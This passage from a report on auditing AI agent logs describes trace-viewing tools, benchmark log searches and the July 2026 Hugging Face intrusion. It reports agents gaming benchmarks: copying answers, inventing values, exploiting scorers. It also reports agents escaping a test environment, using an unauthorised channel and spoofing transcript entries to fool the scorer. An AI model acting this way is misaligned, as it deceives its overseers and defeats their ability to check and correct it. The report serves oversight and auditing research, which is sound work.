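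Most of the 12 participants looked at the agent's process only after the agent had finished, and some watched more closely when a task was risky or ambiguous. They sound more interested in traces than the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, most of whom skipped them. Some of the difference may come from comparing what people want from a trace with what they do with the traces they have.

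VibeTrace divides a task into trace cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. Each card contains a small flowchart of actions, such as reading a file, searching, writing code or running a command. Longer actions have larger symbols, and failed actions are red. A symbol's opacity shows how much text the model processed. The total time, cost and number of model calls appear below the chart. Pointing at an action shows its inputs and output, and selecting it brings up the matching part of the conversation.

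Yan and colleagues say VibeTrace's arrows represent both order in time and cause, but they don't explain how the software identifies a cause. As they define it, a trace event includes the action and its state, output, time and result, but has no field for the earlier event it depended on. AgentTrails, by contrast, draws its links by matching identifiers in the log. Until someone checks VibeTrace's arrows against known dependencies, a reviewer should probably read them as showing only order, and open both actions to see whether one used the other.

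A user can also restart a session from an earlier step. One participant in a later trial asked for a web app that suggests meals, and the agent built it without asking what style he wanted. He didn't like the style, so he went back to the point just before the agent started building and told it to agree on the design with him first. The agent kept the earlier discussion of features and asked him about the style. VibeTrace drew the new attempt as a branch and left the old one visible in grey.

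This feature is meant for correcting an agent, but it could also help a reviewer test whether a step mattered. In the shop session, the manager could restart the agent just after it found the duplicates, tell it to recompute the totals, and see whether the refund figure changed. The model may also do other things differently the second time, so the manager would still have to compare the two branches.

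### Ten questions about ten traces

Yan and colleagues recruited 20 people with experience of coding agents for a controlled study. They took ten extracts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. Each question tested whether people could follow what the agent had done, locate an error, or identify an error's root cause. Each participant answered five questions with VibeTrace's display and five with OpenCode's normal terminal output. A second version of the questionnaire swapped the formats.

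| | VibeTrace | OpenCode's terminal output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Average time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for time). With 20 people answering five questions in each format, wrong answers fell from 24 to 5. This evidence is stronger than AgentGUI's because the study had more participants, used ten different traces, and included some questions that required a diagnosis. But the averages combine all question types, so they don't show how much of the gain came from diagnosis. Multiple-choice questions also supply the possible explanations, which a reviewer normally has to think of.

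The baseline also limits the result. OpenCode's terminal interface is mainly for working with the agent, not for reviewing old sessions. According to its guide, *TUI*, users can type requests, attach files and run shell commands. A developer could therefore ask the agent a question or run a command to inspect the files, but an online questionnaire about recorded extracts presumably didn't allow either. The study shows that a chart is easier to read than terminal output when both are fixed records, but not how much a chart would help a developer at a working terminal.

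VibeTrace can turn a user's corrections into written instructions, called skills, for later tasks. In a benchmark test in the same paper, these skills raised the agent's average success rate on 20 held-out bug-fixing tasks from 65% to 68% and reduced the text it had to process by 23%. This result isn't evidence about how people review sessions, because a program, not a person, made the corrections using the benchmark's own tests.

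In a separate trial, eight experienced users worked with the whole system and rated its usability at 85.9 out of 100. They usually started in the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part and then opened the details. They didn't read the trace from beginning to end. Fast lookup helps people who work this way, provided they already have a question.

### Lookup, diagnosis and error detection

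The invented shop session can show how much the starting point matters:

| Task | What the manager might ask | What the manager already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Which step made totals.csv? | What to look for |
| Diagnosis | The refund total is wrong. Why? | That something went wrong |
| Error detection | Should I accept this report? | Only what the agent was asked to do |

In AgentGUI's study, participants mostly looked up information, though they also answered a few questions about problems in the run. In VibeTrace's study, they answered questions about following a session and diagnosing problems. Neither study required participants to decide, without a prompt, whether something was wrong with a finished piece of work.

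VibeTrace's red symbols mark actions that failed, such as a command that returned an error. People asked what caused a failure go straight to them. In the shop session every command worked, so nothing would be red, even though the total was out of date and the ledger check never happened. Red symbols can also mark harmless failures. One VibeTrace user found three red symbols in a research task. The first marked a web search that had hit a usage limit, but later searches worked. The other two marked errors that explained why the agent had failed to produce the web page he wanted. He got the full explanation from a summary at the end of the run, the kind of text the interviewees distrusted, but he had already opened the errors and could compare the summary with them.

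A display can help with one of these tasks and hardly affect another. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates either raw logs or a debugger that summarises each event and shows how the code changed after each step. On 14 questions about what an agent had done, participants scored 64% with the logs and 67% with the debugger. When they then had to find the bug that had made an agent fail, they succeeded in two of 12 attempts with the logs and six of ten with the debugger.

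In one of those failures, a tool returned a success message without applying the agent's change to the code. Someone reading only such a log can describe every step correctly and still miss the bug. The debugger showed that the code was unchanged. This is the best argument for including file changes in a trace display, and it doesn't depend on the size of the study.

Hutter and Pradel report that the debugger gave a statistically significant advantage on both bugs, but each bug was found by one of the six participants using the logs and three of the five using the debugger. If the four people who found a bug had been split between the groups at random, at least three would have been in the debugger group about one time in five. Participants also knew that the agent had failed because of a bug in its program, so the study tested how well they could diagnose a failure.

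In some studies, it is hard to tell whether participants found the cause of a failure or were told it. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), ten people with technical backgrounds identified the root cause of a failure 42% of the time from a raw trace, 68% with an explanation from a general-purpose model, and 89% with a purpose-built report. But the report included a written explanation of the failure, so participants could often read the answer. The report's automatic classifier categorized failures correctly 82% of the time, and the comparison doesn't show whether people would notice when an explanation was wrong.

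### When nobody announces the error

The laboratory study of hidden defects in code is closer to a test of error detection, although it didn't compare trace displays. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 71 attempts went wrong. In 35 of them, participants made a relevant check that produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those 35 they didn't realise what the evidence meant. A better display might show such evidence sooner, but the person would still have to recognise it.

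Participants wrote three programs with the agent, saw how their solutions had done, and then wrote three more. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks in about 91% of attempts in both rounds, but in the second round more of the checks exposed the defect, and people interpreted them better. One participant said the earlier results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement, but it also suggests that people examine work differently once they know it may contain a mistake. Participants in a diagnosis study know this from the start.

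Whether people fix an error also depends on its type. Nine of 12 people fixed the program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both. The choice of errors alone could therefore raise or lower the detection rate in a study of a trace display, so researchers would need to include several kinds to learn much about the display.

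In one of the two prompt-writing sessions in AgentGUI's traces, the agent copied the answers to its practice questions into the final prompt, which its instructions forbade. The prompt scored 1.00 on those questions and 0.42 on the test. In the other session, the agent noticed it was doing the same thing and rewrote the prompt. The final version scored 0.45 on the test. In one of the image-classification sessions, the agent ran a sealed test twice.

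Zhao and colleagues list these events when describing the traces but don't report whether any participant noticed them. Someone could correctly look up the score of 1.00 without wondering how the agent got it. The two prompt-writing sessions would work well for testing error detection, because their final test scores are almost the same and only one agent broke the rule. Researchers could show each reader one of the sessions, in either interface, and ask whether they would accept the prompt. They could also use the session where the agent followed the rule to measure how often a display leads people to reject good work.

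## Choosing what to read among thousands of sessions: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its score can summarize thousands of sessions, so someone who doubts the score has many sessions to check. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The project, led from Princeton University, took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

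In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) paid people to mark every error in a set of agent traces, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At that speed, reading the leaderboard's 21,730 runs would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

Kapoor and colleagues instead had GPT-5 search 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth of the total. They used Docent, a tool from Transluce in which a language model flags transcripts that match a written description of a behaviour. The transcripts came from four benchmarks: AssistantBench (practical questions that require web research), CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers), SciCode (scientific programming) and TAU-bench Airline (customer service).

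### What the scores didn't show

Some agents tried to get credit without doing the task. On CORE-Bench, an agent is supposed to run a paper's code and report the results. One agent using o4-mini couldn't run a simulation comparing two scheduling programs, so it guessed which one used more energy based on how such programs typically behave. DeepSeek V3 ran into errors and edited the script to insert made-up values. On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a grid of zeros instead of calculating the answer. The benchmark gives a correct guess the same credit as an answer obtained by doing the task.

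A benchmark also typically gives the same score of zero to an agent that makes a costly mistake and to one that declines to act. In the simulated airline, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. In another run, the same model used the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment.

The log search also revealed a fault in the airline test. The agent in the benchmark's official code came with worked examples, and some of these were questions from the test. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded the scores. The bad bookings above come from the same runs. The leak makes the accuracy figures meaningless, but the agents did make the wrong charges, even though they had seen some of the test questions.

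Other scores were probably too low. AssistantBench requires agents to return a blank if they can't find the answer, but the instructions in the software around the model were to return something and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they were abstaining, and these explanations counted as wrong answers. On AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues caution that they can't tell how many of these agents would otherwise have succeeded. Finding out would have required restarting each run from the point of failure with the obstacle removed.

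### Audits since then

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, built a similar tool to search its own evaluation logs for cheating. It found agents that had obtained solutions they weren't supposed to have, and others that had exploited the scoring program. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

*3b1b Talent*, a hiring page from 3Blue1Brown, reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Transluce used Docent to analyze the logs and found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one. It concluded that the time-outs explained the drop. A developer with a deadline might still prefer the older model, but someone who saw only the scores could have assumed that the newer one was worse at the work.

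An audit can also begin with the tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined all 36 tasks in a benchmark called AutoLab and found a shortcut to a better score in 24 of them. In some tasks, the agent's workspace contained files that the scoring program relied on. Others used the same workload for the warm-up and the timed run, so an agent could presumably save its warm-up results and reuse them in the timed run. The audit requires separate evidence that an agent took a shortcut, but a reviewer who knows which tasks have them can start with the sessions on those tasks.

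The choice of sessions limits what an audit can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviews 150 sessions that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and classifies each as a real agent failure, a scorer error, a broken task or a case with insufficient evidence. This can reveal sessions that should have passed. A reviewer who suspects an inflated score has to sample the passes, because a sample of failures contains no sessions wrongly scored as passes.

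Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, collected coding sessions by five models and found 65 categories of task that none of the models could solve. On these, the models often behaved alike, fabricating evidence, presenting placeholder output as real results or stopping early. This is another reason why, when one model passes a task that every other model fails, its session is worth reading.

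### From a definition to a reading list

Searching logs in this way takes five steps:

1. The reviewer writes a definition of the behaviour. "Cheating" is too vague, because a concept that people recognise easily can be hard to describe, and Transluce warns that model judges take definitions literally. For AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues defined a tool-use failure as at least two failed attempts in a row at the same navigation step, with no change of approach.
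2. A model reads every session and flags the passages that fit, with its reasons.
3. The reviewer reads each flagged passage in context, including what the agent did next.
4. The reviewer revises the definition to deal with false alarms and borderline cases, and the model reads the sessions again.
5. The reviewer reads a random sample of the sessions that the model didn't flag, to estimate how many it missed.

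One AssistantBench question shows why the third step is necessary. The task was to find the closest place to eat near a Connecticut state park that is still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. While searching the web, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the benchmark's own data, which listed the answer as McDonald's. This was one of eight cases in which agents found an answer online. The agent then searched for the opening hours of a McDonald's near the park to check the answer, although the flagged passage alone looks like cheating. In another session, the same model recognised a page of benchmark data and kept looking for the real source. GPT-4.1 found an answer in a summary of a research paper and decided not to use it.

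After reading these sessions, a reviewer might replace "found the answer" with two definitions, one for coming across a leaked answer and one for relying on it. The McDonald's session would probably still count as relying on it, since the agent learned what to search for from the leak. The reviewer should then test the new definitions on sessions not used to write them, because the definitions may fit the original few sessions better than the rest.

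The way a study defines a category can also build in the result it reports. For AssistantBench, a run counted as hitting an obstacle only if it ended without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed. GPT-5 flagged an obstacle in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones, a ratio of almost 25 to 1. The 56% is useful as the share of failed runs that probably crashed, but the ratio is little help in judging how much crashes matter.

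Kapoor and colleagues refined their definitions repeatedly and checked some of the flags by hand. People agreed with 87% of 49 flags for ignored instructions on AssistantBench, all 31 flags for agents checking their own work on CORE-Bench, and 94% of 36 flags for ignored instructions on TAU-bench. (The paper's text has SciCode as the third benchmark, but its results table has TAU-bench.) These checks covered three of 24 definitions, none of them for cheating. The examples of shortcuts are convincing because the paper shows the passages, but the hand checks don't measure how many of the other cheating flags were right.

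The researchers left out the fifth step. They measured precision but not recall, because checking for missed cases would have meant reading long transcripts that the model had not flagged. The total number of cases therefore can't be estimated from the number they found.

Transluce now recommends a different way to use Docent, in which the tool drafts an editable plan with one step that asks a question about each transcript and another that groups the answers. This suits someone who wants to know why a model fails but doesn't yet have a behaviour to define. Grouping can hide rare problems, though. In OpenAI's worked example of the method, which uses invented car orders, the default minimum group size is 24 sessions, so a fault that appeared in only ten wouldn't form its own group.

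### How many sessions to read

Suppose a benchmark produces 1,000 sessions and ten of them are faulty. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing any particular faulty session and about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten, which leaves about a 40% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 260 sessions. CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

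Now suppose a model catches eight of the ten faulty sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The reviewer then reads about 58 sessions and, if they judge each one correctly, finds the eight faulty ones. The other two are among the roughly 942 sessions the model didn't flag.

| What the reviewer reads | Sessions read | Faulty sessions found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 50 | 0.5 |
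| 260 at random | 260 | 2.6 |
| Everything the model flagged | 58 | 8 |
| Everything flagged, and 50 of the rest at random | 108 | 8.1 |

The fifth step tests the model, even though the last row suggests that the extra 50 sessions will probably contain no faults. If the model had flagged only two of a much larger number of faulty sessions, a random sample would probably include some of those it missed. But a sample of 50 is a weak test. If it contains no faults, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the unflagged sessions include no more than about 50 faulty ones. Reviewers can check for kinds of faults the model misses with less work by adding some sessions with known faults and counting how many it flags, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

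In this example, only about one flag in seven is correct. If the fault were common, with 500 faulty sessions out of 1,000, the same model would catch 400 and wrongly flag 25, so 94% of its flags would be correct. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged an ignored instruction in 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, so the behaviour was common. The 87% precision that Kapoor and colleagues found for that definition in their hand checks wouldn't carry over to something as rare as looking up the answers.

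The number of faulty sessions also isn't enough to tell whether the benchmark's conclusion is wrong. If all ten are undeserved passes, counting them as failures lowers the overall pass rate by one percentage point. But if the 1,000 sessions were split evenly among ten models and one model produced all ten undeserved passes, its score would fall by ten points. That could easily change its rank, so it makes sense to count confirmed faults separately for each model.

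At the rate in *TRAIL*, reading 108 sessions would still take 54 to 72 hours. The *TRAIL* annotators were looking for every kind of error, so a reviewer who has one definition and starts from a flagged passage should be much quicker.

### How well models locate an error

A flag is most useful if it points to the right place in the session. *TRAIL* was an early test of whether models can do this. It has 148 traces of agents doing web research or fixing software, in which people marked 841 errors. A model had to find each error and name its type. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested in May 2025, got both right for 18% of the errors in web research and 5% in coding. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding traces, which were too long for them. The task was also strict, since many of the errors were minor, such as bad formatting.

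Newer systems do better, partly because they don't make a model read the raw trace from beginning to end. *CodeTracer* describes a program that arranges a coding session as a tree. Steps that only inspect something stay together, and a step that changes the code or the system starts a new branch. A model then searches the tree for steps that contributed to the failure. With GPT-5, an average of 45% of the steps it picked were correct, and it found 51% of the steps it should have. When GPT-5 worked from raw logs, those figures were 17% and 21%. The tree also roughly halved the amount of text the model had to process.

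*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) addresses a narrower task, which is to find the earliest decisive error in each of 102 failed coding sessions averaging about 52 steps. This error is the first step where a different action could have led the agent to succeed. The system first uses the failed test to guess which phase went wrong. It hides most of the tool output, apart from code changes and error messages, and lets the model reopen anything hidden. On average, it hid the output of 95% of steps, and the model reopened about a fifth of those.

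With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system named the exact step in 52.0% of sessions and came within three steps in 65.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 55.9% and 70.6%. When Claude read the whole trace at once, it found the exact step in only 24.5%. The two annotators agreed on the step fairly often, though not always (Cohen's kappa 0.78). To check the final labels, they corrected the marked step in 30 sessions and let the agent continue, and the agent succeeded every time.

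When the system chose the wrong step, it chose one that was too late 81% of the time, by an average of 14.5 steps. It was worst at finding errors in the first fifth of a session, where it found only 19% to 26% of them, depending on the model. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start may work consistently towards the wrong goal, so the mistake becomes visible only when the agent edits the code or a test fails. If the flagged step looks like a consequence of something earlier, the reviewer should check the earlier steps, starting with the original plan.

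*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) also found that reading less text can make diagnosis more accurate. Its system first picks out the record that probably contains the error, then identifies the type of error from that record alone. It got the agent, the step and the type of error all correct in 77% of cases, compared with 69% when it used the same location but diagnosed the error from the full trace. Researchers are also building larger tests, such as *SearchAuditor* (2026), for which experts annotated 1,243 failed web-research sessions.

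Like the AgentStepper study, the tests in *CodeTracer* and *TrajAudit* measured how well known failures were diagnosed, so they don't show how well a model would find undeserved passes. When an agent passes by looking up the answer, there is no failed test and perhaps no error message. But a model that only has to decide whether a person should read a session doesn't need to name the exact step where something went wrong.

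### Letting a model read first

The main argument for using a model first is that it can read every session, including those nobody would have thought to open. In the earlier example, a reviewer with time for about 50 sessions finds an average of eight faulty ones by using a model's flags and 0.5 by choosing at random. The advantage would disappear only if the model were very poor. Even a model that caught just one of the ten faulty sessions, while flagging as many good sessions as in that example, would give the reviewer about twice as many faults as 50 random sessions would.

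Using a model to read the sessions also makes the reviews more consistent, which is particularly important for a leaderboard. If one person reads one model's sessions strictly and another reads a rival's more generously, the comparison is unfair. A model reviewer applies the same written definitions to every session and can reread them all if a definition changes. A person who revised a definition after 500 sessions would be reluctant to start over.

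But a model can be consistently wrong. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge for all their log searches, and it was also one of the agents under review. If GPT-5 fills a gap with an estimate as an agent, it may also fail to flag that estimate as a judge, which would make its own sessions look cleaner than they were. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 apply one of the AssistantBench definitions, and the two judges mostly agreed (kappa 0.82). This makes an error specific to one model less likely, but both models could miss the same faults. A reviewer could test for favouritism by sampling unflagged sessions from each agent and comparing how many faults the judge missed.

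Judges can also be too lenient, like the model Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check agents' claims. The effect depends on what the judge is asked to flag. When asked to flag bad behaviour, a lenient judge leaves faulty sessions off the reading list, so nobody sees them. If it is looking for good behaviour, such as an agent checking its own work, it flags too many sessions, and the reviewer will notice when reading them. For a serious fault, the reviewer can ask the judge to flag doubtful cases too, and accept more false alarms.

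The hardest faults for a model to find are those nobody has described. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) drew up its list of threats to benchmark scores after people closely read hundreds of logs. In one example, an agent searches a project's Git history and finds later versions of the code it is supposed to write. Someone who hadn't seen this happen might define cheating only as searching the web for answers, and a model using that definition would pass sessions in which the agent used the Git history instead.

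A reviewer should therefore read some sessions before writing definitions. Twenty would be enough to show what ordinary sessions look like and turn up some common problems. Half could be passes and half failures, chosen at random from several agents. After that, the model's flags are the best guide to what to read next. A second model from another company can also read the same sessions. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so those sessions are worth reading even if the first model flagged nothing.

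## Reviewing with missing or altered logs: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike the leaderboard's reviewers, who could open a transcript of any run they doubted, investigators of a security incident often have to find the records first, and those records may be incomplete or false. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies and several outside groups then tried to work out what the agents had done, and each had a different part of the record.

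### Rebuilding 17,613 actions

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 27 July it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline covers actions from the early morning of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. A companion page that replays the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 actions.

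The agents had taken over a computer outside Hugging Face and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that computer. It matched the actions in those logs to shell commands and then to entries in its own platform logs, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Reading all 17,613 actions at one a minute would take just over 12 days without a break, or about 37 eight-hour working days. Even reading one action from each cluster at that rate would take 13 working days. The agents averaged almost three actions a minute, so someone reading one a minute during the intrusion would have fallen further behind every hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, or more than five a minute.

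Hugging Face called it impractical to reconstruct this many actions by hand. The few that mattered were mixed in with thousands of failed attempts whose traces were spread across several systems.

Much of the material was also encoded. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets that the agents had exposed, and the company found the rest only after working out the encoding. Someone who searches a trace for a word and finds nothing, as the shop's manager did with the ledger, may be missing a record that is there in a form the search can't match.

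Hugging Face had AI models do most of the log reading. It first tried commercial models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, and advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

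On 16 July, the company described its roughly 17,000 events as the full log of the attacker's actions. The later timeline counts only the actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover", from "some of the agent logs", and reports that the models deciphered "most" of the encoded material. The total is therefore a minimum, and the number of missing actions can't be determined from it.

Outsiders supplied a little more evidence. A threat-monitoring group found two public repositories where the agents stored working files. Its account, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, lists 544 objects, of which the group retrieved 510. The objects cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign, but the group collected them separately, so they can be used to check the companies' logs. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers published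 in September, also relies on public information and reports that the agents tried to remove traces of their work.

### One agent or seven hundred

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), although Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as a single autonomous agent. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they weren't supposed to have. Hugging Face didn't have this material.

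The two accounts also differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test, and presented this as an inference. It was a sensible one, because the only customer content the agent opened was five datasets apparently connected with such tests. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them already believed their task was impossible.

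A reviewer with only the platform logs could hardly have found this out. A log can record that a process opened a file without recording which of 700 agents was responsible or why. Recovering more logs of the same kind would have added actions to the 17,613 but probably would not have corrected either mistake.

### Missing entries and false ones

Most of OpenAI's transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environment had wiped recent history. An unknown share ended too early. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

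To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. This is the auditors' test for completeness, with the message board as the separate source. METR concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, that estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

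The test can't reveal an action that left no message on the board. The two sources also weren't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied both. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had, but the investigators had no copy from another source to compare them with.

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign of a larger deception, though it can't rule one out. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and some of the agents under investigation ran on the same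 model.

These 96 transcripts show that an agent can sometimes get control of part of the software that records its tool calls. When that happens, a captured link is no more reliable than a declared one.

### Chaining records with hashes

Hugging Face could show that the intruders hadn't altered the software it publishes, even though they had gained permission to change source code. It compared the published packages with their expected hashes, and they matched, according to noze. A log needs a different arrangement, because it grows all the time and has no expected final contents. The usual method is to make the hash of each record depend on the one before:

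hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ∥ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose the agent in the shop session had deleted 40 rows of sales data and the log had three records. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Hash in the original log | Hash if record 2 says "4 rows" |
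|---|---|---|
| 1. Read sales.csv | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Deleted 40 rows | b40a | e852 |
| 3. Reported the refund total | 19d3 | 5f77 |

If someone changes "40 rows" to "4 rows" and leaves the hashes alone, a reviewer who recalculates the second hash gets e852 instead of b40a and knows that something is wrong. Replacing b40a with e852 causes a mismatch at the third hash, which was calculated from b40a.

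But the log's operator can recalculate every hash from the change onwards. The altered log then contains 7c1e, e852 and 5f77, and each hash matches its record. The operator can also remove record 2 and reseal the remaining two. Removing record 3 is even easier, because the first two records already form a valid chain.

To prevent this, an outside party has to hold the number of records and the latest hash, in this case 3 and 19d3. Any of these changes would then give a log that is too short or has the wrong third hash. The outside party needs the count because even an unaltered log keeps growing, and when it has 500 records, the party has to know that 19d3 belongs to the third. Records added since the last deposit remain unprotected, so a team has to decide how many it could accept losing and deposit a new count and hash before more than that accumulate.

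A digital signature shows who sealed the log, but an operator who holds the signing key can also sign an altered version, so the outside party is still needed.

If OpenAI had chained its transcripts in July and given the latest hashes and a record count to an outside party, METR could have checked in August that nobody had changed the transcripts in between. The count would also have revealed a reset that wiped recent records, because it would have been higher than the number of records left. These measures wouldn't have recovered the lost records or exposed the false ones, though. "SPOOFTEST" was already in the transcript when the software recorded it, so the chain would have preserved it.

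The method adds little delay. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe their own tool, Aegis, which checks each tool call against a set of rules before it runs and adds a signed record to a hash chain. The record contains the tool's name, its inputs and output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, checking and recording added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At that rate, Aegis would have added about two and a half minutes in total to the 17,613 actions at Hugging Face.

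However, Wang and colleagues find in their survey that few systems report tamper-evident traces. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues compare with their own, only two protect records against undetected changes.

### Five conditions for an audit

A sealed log can still lack the information a reviewer needs. Nian and colleagues argue that an audit can reach a sound verdict only if the system meets five conditions. The last column of this table applies them to the July intrusion, which their paper doesn't discuss.

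| Condition | Auditor's question | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, and an unknown number are missing |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Hugging Face lacked the agents' messages and reasoning; METR had most of them |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | No, because the agents' instructions allowed only one route to a solution |
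| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | One agent in Hugging Face's account, about 700 in METR's |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | About 7% of METR's transcripts contain false entries |

Nian and colleagues measure the first condition by both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details preserved for each action. The second measure is needed because a log may record that an agent queried a database but omit the query's text and results, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent asked for or received.

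Lifecycle coverage includes retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In one example, a company's agent looks up customer records and sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a rule blocked the first version of the email or that a person approved a reworded version. Without those records, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the email normally or found a way around the rule.

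An auditor who checks a rule against a log can conclude that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record isn't enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail that none of the relevant records contains, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, if the shop requires a manager's approval before an agent deletes sales data, but the log has no place to record approvals, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent had one.

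It can be hard to tell whether a step never happened or the software failed to record it, as with the shop's missing ledger check. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase so that a gap would be visible, but they consider the problem unsolved. An outside count of records can rule out later deletion, but not the possibility that the software never recorded the step.

The five conditions are a useful checklist, but they aren't yet a tested procedure. Nian and colleagues haven't carried out a complete audit of one system, and they don't say how high the measures need to be. They also restrict the rules to ones a program can check, such as "get approval before deleting", which excludes rules like "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer".

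### Recovering authorship from the text alone

If the logs are gone, the agents' writing may still hold some information. Nian and colleagues tested a method they call implicit execution tracing. As each agent writes, the system slightly shifts that agent's word choices according to a secret key. Readers don't notice, but an auditor with the keys can test which agent's pattern fits each stretch of text. A program scores each part of the text against the patterns and marks where the best match changes.

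The researchers tested this on groups of four to six agents that worked in a line, around a central agent or in a branching tree. They removed the logs, the agents' names and the divisions between their contributions, leaving only the combined text.

- The method credited 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a report of 1,000 tokens, between 130 and 180 or so would go to the wrong one.
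- The overlap between recovered and true passages was 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. If a passage is 100 words long, an overlap of about 0.83 means that the recovered version starts and ends some nine words off.
- The order in which one agent's text followed another's scored 0.912 to 0.949 for similarity to the true order.

Results were much worse in a separate test of damaged records. With all agent identifiers stripped, the method attributed 21.51% to 24.45% correctly, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time. The measure may be stricter than naming the right agent, since the alternatives scored far below chance, but an auditor couldn't blame a particular agent on such evidence.

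Even when the method works well, it recovers only who wrote what, and in what order. Suppose three agents had produced the shop's report and the logs were lost. An auditor might learn which agent wrote "checked against the ledger", but not whether any of them had opened a ledger. The method can't recover a tool call's inputs, show which version of clean.csv an agent used, or establish which agents communicated. Nian and colleagues say that it also can't check rules or repair altered records, and that they haven't tested it against someone who tries to destroy the pattern. It couldn't help Hugging Face because it has to be running before the agents start writing.

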